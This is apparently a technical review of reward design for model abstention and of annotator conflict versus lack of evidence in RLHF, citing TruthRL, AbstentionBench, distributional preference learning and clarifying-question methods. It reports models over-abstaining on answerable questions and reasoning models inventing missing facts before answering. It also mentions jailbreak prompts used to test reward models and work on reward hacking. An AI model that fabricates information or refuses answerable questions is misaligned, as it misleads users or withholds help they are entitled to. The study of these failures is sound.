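*TruthRL* (2025) uses a three-valued reward in training: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for an incorrect answer. The paper compares this with a two-valued reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. The two-valued reward does not discourage guessing, because "I don't know" receives the same −1 as an incorrect answer.

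The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those with a higher reward than the group's average. Suppose it samples eight answers to each of two questions. The table shows how far each kind of answer lies above or below the average. (GRPO then rescales these numbers, which does not change their signs.)

| Eight sampled answers | Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
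|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 right, 2 "I don't know", 6 wrong | two values | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0 right, 2 "I don't know", 6 wrong | three values | – | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 right, 2 "I don't know", 2 wrong | two values | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 right, 2 "I don't know", 2 wrong | three values | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

On the first question, the two-valued reward gives the model no learning signal, while the three-valued reward encourages it to abstain. On the second, the three-valued reward discourages abstention, though less strongly than it discourages errors. In general, the three-valued reward reinforces "I don't know" when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the sample. *TruthRL* reports that abstention rose steadily during training in one group of questions and fell in another.

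The reward can still lead to too much abstention. A model that is right 40% of the time on some type of question gets the highest expected reward by never answering it. Once all eight samples say "I don't know", they all earn 0, and with no difference between them, training no longer encourages the model to answer. It may then keep abstaining on questions that it could have learned to answer. These abstentions earn the same reward as abstentions on questions that have no answer.

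### Measuring whether a model abstains when it should

Checking for overuse of abstention requires questions that a model should answer as well as questions that it shouldn't. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, which include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and labels each question by whether abstention is appropriate. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. For some mathematics and science questions, the researchers removed the background information and kept only the final question.

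The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A second measure, precision, is the share of abstentions that were appropriate. If half of the questions are unanswerable, a model that always abstains has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. Precision was generally high, so the models' main error was answering when they should have abstained.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. In a separate series of models, abstention fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, as one would expect if that training never rewards "I don't know".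 Abstention increased, without much loss of precision, when instructions listed the situations that call for it. All these models are several generations old, so the size of the effects may be different in newer ones.

The benchmark's label does not record the reason for abstaining. The benchmark has six types of question, including some that lack essential information, some that rest on a false assumption, and some whose answer depends on personal viewpoint. The first of these resembles a lack of evidence and the last may involve a conflict, but a model gets the same credit for abstaining on either. The AI judge that detects abstention can answer only "yes" or "no", and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked.

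The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing in another way. It takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", but it is not the share of all answers that are false. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 10 has a rate of 50%. A model that gets 20 right, gets 4 wrong and abstains on 76 has a rate of 5%, although it may have given up on many questions that it could have answered. A model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. Training on this rate alone would therefore reward the overuse of "I don't know", so developers also need to score correct answers.

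## Using the conflict label and the no-evidence label differently

Extra options on an annotation form take time and need guidelines, so they are worth having only if they change what a developer does. A developer can use the conflict and no-evidence labels to decide which items need more labels and to change what a model learns from the items that stay undecided.

### Where the next four labels should go

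Suppose two pairs of answers are undecided. Nobody has judged the first pair, and twenty annotators have split 10–10 on the second. The best estimate of the share of annotators who would prefer A is 50% for both. A Beta distribution describes how uncertain that estimate is. With a flat prior, which treats every share as equally likely at the start, and n evenly split votes, its standard deviation is

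1 / (2√(n + 3))

| Votes so far | Standard deviation now | After four more votes, split 2–2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 10–10 | 0.104 | 0.096 |

Four labels remove about a third of the uncertainty about the first pair and less than a tenth of the uncertainty about the second.

The formula counts guesses as evidence, as do the counts in subjective logic. More labels help with a pair that nobody has looked at, but resolving a pair that annotators have marked "can't tell" takes a lawyer, a reliable source or the missing facts.

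The 10–10 pair needs a decision. Someone can rank the criteria and add the ranking to the guidelines, or look for a response that both groups would accept. For annotators who represent the public, Coyne suggests starting with majority rule, particularly when people who lose one vote have other chances to win.

Machine learning researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data would reduce it and aleatoric if more data would not. *JUCAL* (2026) recommends collecting more labelled examples when epistemic uncertainty dominates, and measuring more about each example when aleatoric uncertainty does. For the tenant's question, measuring more could mean recording the country, or asking about accuracy and clarity separately.

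Experiments on choosing training examples only partly support this advice. In *probly* (2026), selecting items by total uncertainty consistently beat selecting them by epistemic uncertainty alone, perhaps because ambiguous items lie near the boundary that a classifier has to learn. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) warns that selecting by total uncertainty often wastes labels on noise, but that selecting only by epistemic uncertainty leaves the model too few noisy examples to learn how noisy they are. For preference pairs, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared selection by uncertainty with random choice at equal budgets and found random choice hard to beat. These experiments are a reason to include some contested items in the training data, but they did not test whether a twenty-first label on the same item is worth buying.

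### How an ordinary reward model settles a conflict

If the developer does nothing about conflicts, training the reward model resolves them anyway. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when annotators' choices depend on "hidden context", a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons that each answer wins. Hidden context is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they applied.

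The loss is lowest when the model's predicted wins for each answer add up to the wins annotators gave it. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so an answer with more actual wins gets a higher score. The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that each answer can take any score.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups of readers. The numbers show how much each group values a summary. The last column assumes that everyone votes for the summary they value more and tosses a coin if they value two equally.

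| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% |
| medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 67% |
| long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% |

The medium summary gets the highest score even though it has the lowest average value. The votes do not record that groups 1 and 2 care much more about length than group 3 does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

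A Borda ranking can also depend on how often each option appears in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and found that changing those frequencies could alter the ranking for 20% of the questions. A conflict label does not correct this, but it identifies the pairs where the developer should check whether the Borda ranking is acceptable.

### Penalizing uncertain answers

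One way to use information about conflict is to be cautious with answers whose scores vary widely. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The data given to the reward models did not show which criterion applied to each comparison. The researchers then used jailbreak prompts, written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

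| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| single score | helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| single score | harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| single score | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| distribution, average score | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| distribution, cautious score | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the first percentile of the predicted distribution. The improvement came from this cautious rule rather than from predicting a distribution, since the average score did worse than the ordinary model. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so the table shows only which replies such training would favour. The original data also recorded the criterion for each comparison. A developer who keeps that record can train a separate model for each criterion and decide explicitly how to combine them.

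Later work has extended the idea. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, choosing the best of several answers by a lower percentile also gave better answers, as judged by another reward model. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several earlier rules are special cases of one formula, where E is the average over the possible rewards r:

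cautious score = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

A large β gives the average reward, and a β close to zero gives the worst case. If the rewards are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With β = 1, an answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 scores −0.13. A safer answer with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores higher, at 0.38.

The formula works the same way whether the spread comes from conflict or from a lack of evidence. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method models only hidden context, so its predicted spread would remain even with unlimited labels. Estimating uncertainty from limited data requires another method, such as an ensemble, which is a set of reward models whose scores tend to differ where the data are consistent with more than one answer. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four such methods and found no overall winner.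 The model's size and starting point mattered most. The paper did not test the methods in reinforcement learning, so it is unclear which would help most there.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble to measure the model's uncertainty, and variation between annotators to measure uncertainty in the labels. The method then combines the two measures to discount the reward. Singha reports almost no safety violations, even with substantial noise in the annotations. However, the combined discount doesn't show which kind of uncertainty caused it.

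An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows why that can matter. A chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US. Suppose that mentioning the grants is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to everyone else. The average is 1.2, so the chatbot should mention them. A majority vote would leave them out, and so would the cautious score, because the first percentile is −1. Caution makes sense when nobody has evidence about a reply, or when the objections concern serious harm. Here, caution would mean withholding important information from a minority to spare the majority a minor inconvenience.

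### Four ways to train on an undecided pair

A developer can also change how each undecided pair enters training:

| Treatment | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| leave the pair out | nobody has evidence | training places no direct limit on the margin |
| hold the margin near zero | a tie, or an even split where either answer is acceptable | the model does not learn what people disagree about |
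| condition on the user | lasting differences in taste or values | it needs data on who gave each label |
| reward a third response | the user can supply the missing fact, or both answers are poor | the model may ask too often |

Leaving a pair out of training is the natural treatment for a no-evidence label. Shirali and colleagues argue for also leaving out conflicts when the aim is to maximise average value. Suppose three equally large groups have margins of 4, −1 and −1 between A and B, an average of 0.67. A gets 51% of the votes, so ordinary training gives a margin of only 0.03. If one person from each group votes and we keep only unanimous results, A wins 7.4 times as often as B. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, and dividing by three gives the correct average of 0.67.

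Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best model for this aim must discard every pair on which the groups disagree. In the three-group example, only 8% of pairs would get a unanimous vote, so most of the data would be discarded. Their experiment avoided discarding pairs by having simulated users vote again until they agreed, which real annotators would not do. The DPO model's agreement with the average value rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers suggest training a reward model for each group instead and relabelling the pairs with the average of the scores, which uses all the data but requires more training and storage.

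**Conditioning on the user.** *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model an inferred description of the user, so that it doesn't have to average over everyone. According to *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026), choices between two answers are not enough to identify hidden preferences when each person makes only a limited number of choices, no matter how many people take part, but rankings of three or more answers are enough. Shirali and colleagues show that linking two labels from the same annotator makes it possible to estimate how much preferences vary, so storing an anonymous annotator ID is an easy first step. Conditioning does not suit conflicts about facts, such as a legal deadline, because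 the correct answer does not depend on the user's preferences.

**Rewarding a third response.** The tenant has not said which country they live in, so the best reply may be a question. Annotators usually judge only the next message, so a clarifying question can look like an incomplete answer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) instead judge the answer that follows the user's reply. If two of four tenants live in England and two in Scotland, an answer about English law helps two of them, while a question followed by the right answer helps all four. When the scores are equal, they prefer the direct answer, which discourages needless questions. In tests with simulated users, training on these labels raised F1 scores by 4–5% compared with standard preference labels.

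A label for ambiguity can also enter the reward directly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) adds 0.3 to the reward if a model asks about an ambiguous query, and subtracts 0.3 if it fails to ask or if it asks about a clear one. A second reward measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. On questions about financial tables, the larger model never asked before reinforcement learning. Afterward, it asked about 87% of the ambiguous queries and 26% of the clear ones. When it was trained without the 0.3 adjustment, it asked about far fewer ambiguous queries.

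Only 16% of the queries in that dataset are ambiguous, though. At those rates, about 60% of the conversations in which the model asked a question would have started with a clear query. The ambiguity label also has to mean that the user can supply the missing information. If lawyers disagree about how the law applies, asking the tenant another question won't settle it, so the chatbot should explain both views.

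### Asking about ignorance first and conflict second

*INFOGATHERER* (2026) presents a system that uses the distinction while it talks to a user. It starts with an incomplete medical or legal question and a collection of documents, and asks follow-up questions until it can choose an answer. It represents its beliefs as Dempster–Shafer masses and measures two kinds of uncertainty:

nonspecificity = Σ m(S) log₂(2^|S| − 1)
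discord = −Σ m(S) log₂ m(S)

Here m(S) is the mass on a set of options S, and |S| is the number of options in it. With two options, the measures distinguish states that have the same probability:

| Belief | Probability of A | Nonspecificity | Discord |
|---|---|---|---|
| all mass on "A or B" | 0.5 | 1.58 | 0 |
| half on A, half on B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The system first picks questions that should reduce nonspecificity. Once nonspecificity is low enough, it picks questions that should reduce discord. It answers when one option reaches a probability of 85%, and abstains if no option has reached that after 15 turns.

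To test whether this helps, the researchers replaced the masses with ordinary probabilities:

| Language model and subject | Correct, masses | Correct, probabilities | Turns, masses | Turns, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, law | 66.5% | 61.3% | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 32B, law | 64.3% | 57.9% | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 nano, medicine | 69.3% | 67.5% | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, medicine | 68.1% | 64.2% | 7.1 | 8.0 |

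With a language model playing the users, the masses did better every time and needed fewer turns. The legal test has only 211 questions, so the 5.2-point gap for GPT-5 nano amounts to about 11 questions. The comparison changes both how beliefs are represented and the order of questioning, so the gain may come simply from representing ignorance rather than from dealing with it first.

The system does not keep conflict and ignorance fully separate either. It merges evidence with Yager's rule, so if two documents flatly contradict each other, nonspecificity rises and the system treats the conflict as missing information.

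### Is one number enough?

A model eventually has to act, and it needs only one score per option to choose between them. Even the system in *INFOGATHERER* converts its masses into a single probability to decide when to stop. If no more information is available and the options are fixed, a distinction can affect the choice only by changing the scores.

But a developer, or a model that can ask questions, also has to decide whether to find out more, which depends on how far the estimate could move. One more vote is far more useful for the unlabelled pair than for the pair with a 10–10 split. Both estimates start at 0.50, but a single vote for A raises the first to 0.67 and the second only to 0.52.

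The developer can also calculate the number later if the dataset records how many annotators chose A, B, "tie", "conflict" and "can't tell". A short program can turn those counts into a soft label, a majority verdict or a cautious score, and a different developer can apply a different rule. Nobody can recover the counts from a stored 0.5. Richer labels therefore keep more options open, but developers may not use those options, and the labels may not be worth collecting.

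### When the labels pay for themselves

Suppose 1,000 pairs are undecided, 600 because of a conflict and 400 because annotators lacked evidence. The developer wants to buy four more labels for each pair that lacks evidence. Without the distinction, all 1,000 pairs look the same and the bill is 4,000 labels, 2,400 of them for conflicts that more votes will hardly change. Asking one annotator per pair for the reason might cost half as much as a label, or 500 in total. The saving then depends on how accurately annotators report the reason:

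| Wrong reasons | Total cost, in labels | Pairs that lack evidence and get no more labels |
|---|---|---|
| not asked | 4,000 | 0 |
| 0% | 2,100 | 0 |
| 30% | 2,340 | 120 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 200 |

At a 50% error rate, the reasons are worthless, because the developer could pick half of the pairs at random without paying for the question. These figures are invented, but a developer can estimate the real error rate by having experts check a sample. Annotators who use "conflict" in different ways would add another kind of hidden context.

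If a no-evidence label removes a pair from training, annotators who press "can't tell" to save effort will remove the hardest pairs, and the reward model will be less reliable on similar ones. Requiring annotators to choose a response even when they press "can't tell" limits the damage. Comparing how often annotators abstain on the same kinds of pair helps identify those who are avoiding work.

A developer with a fixed dataset, no budget for experts and a model that cannot ask questions has few ways to use the distinction between the two labels. If the developer only wants to rank a few models overall, extra votes are probably a better use of the money than extra labels.
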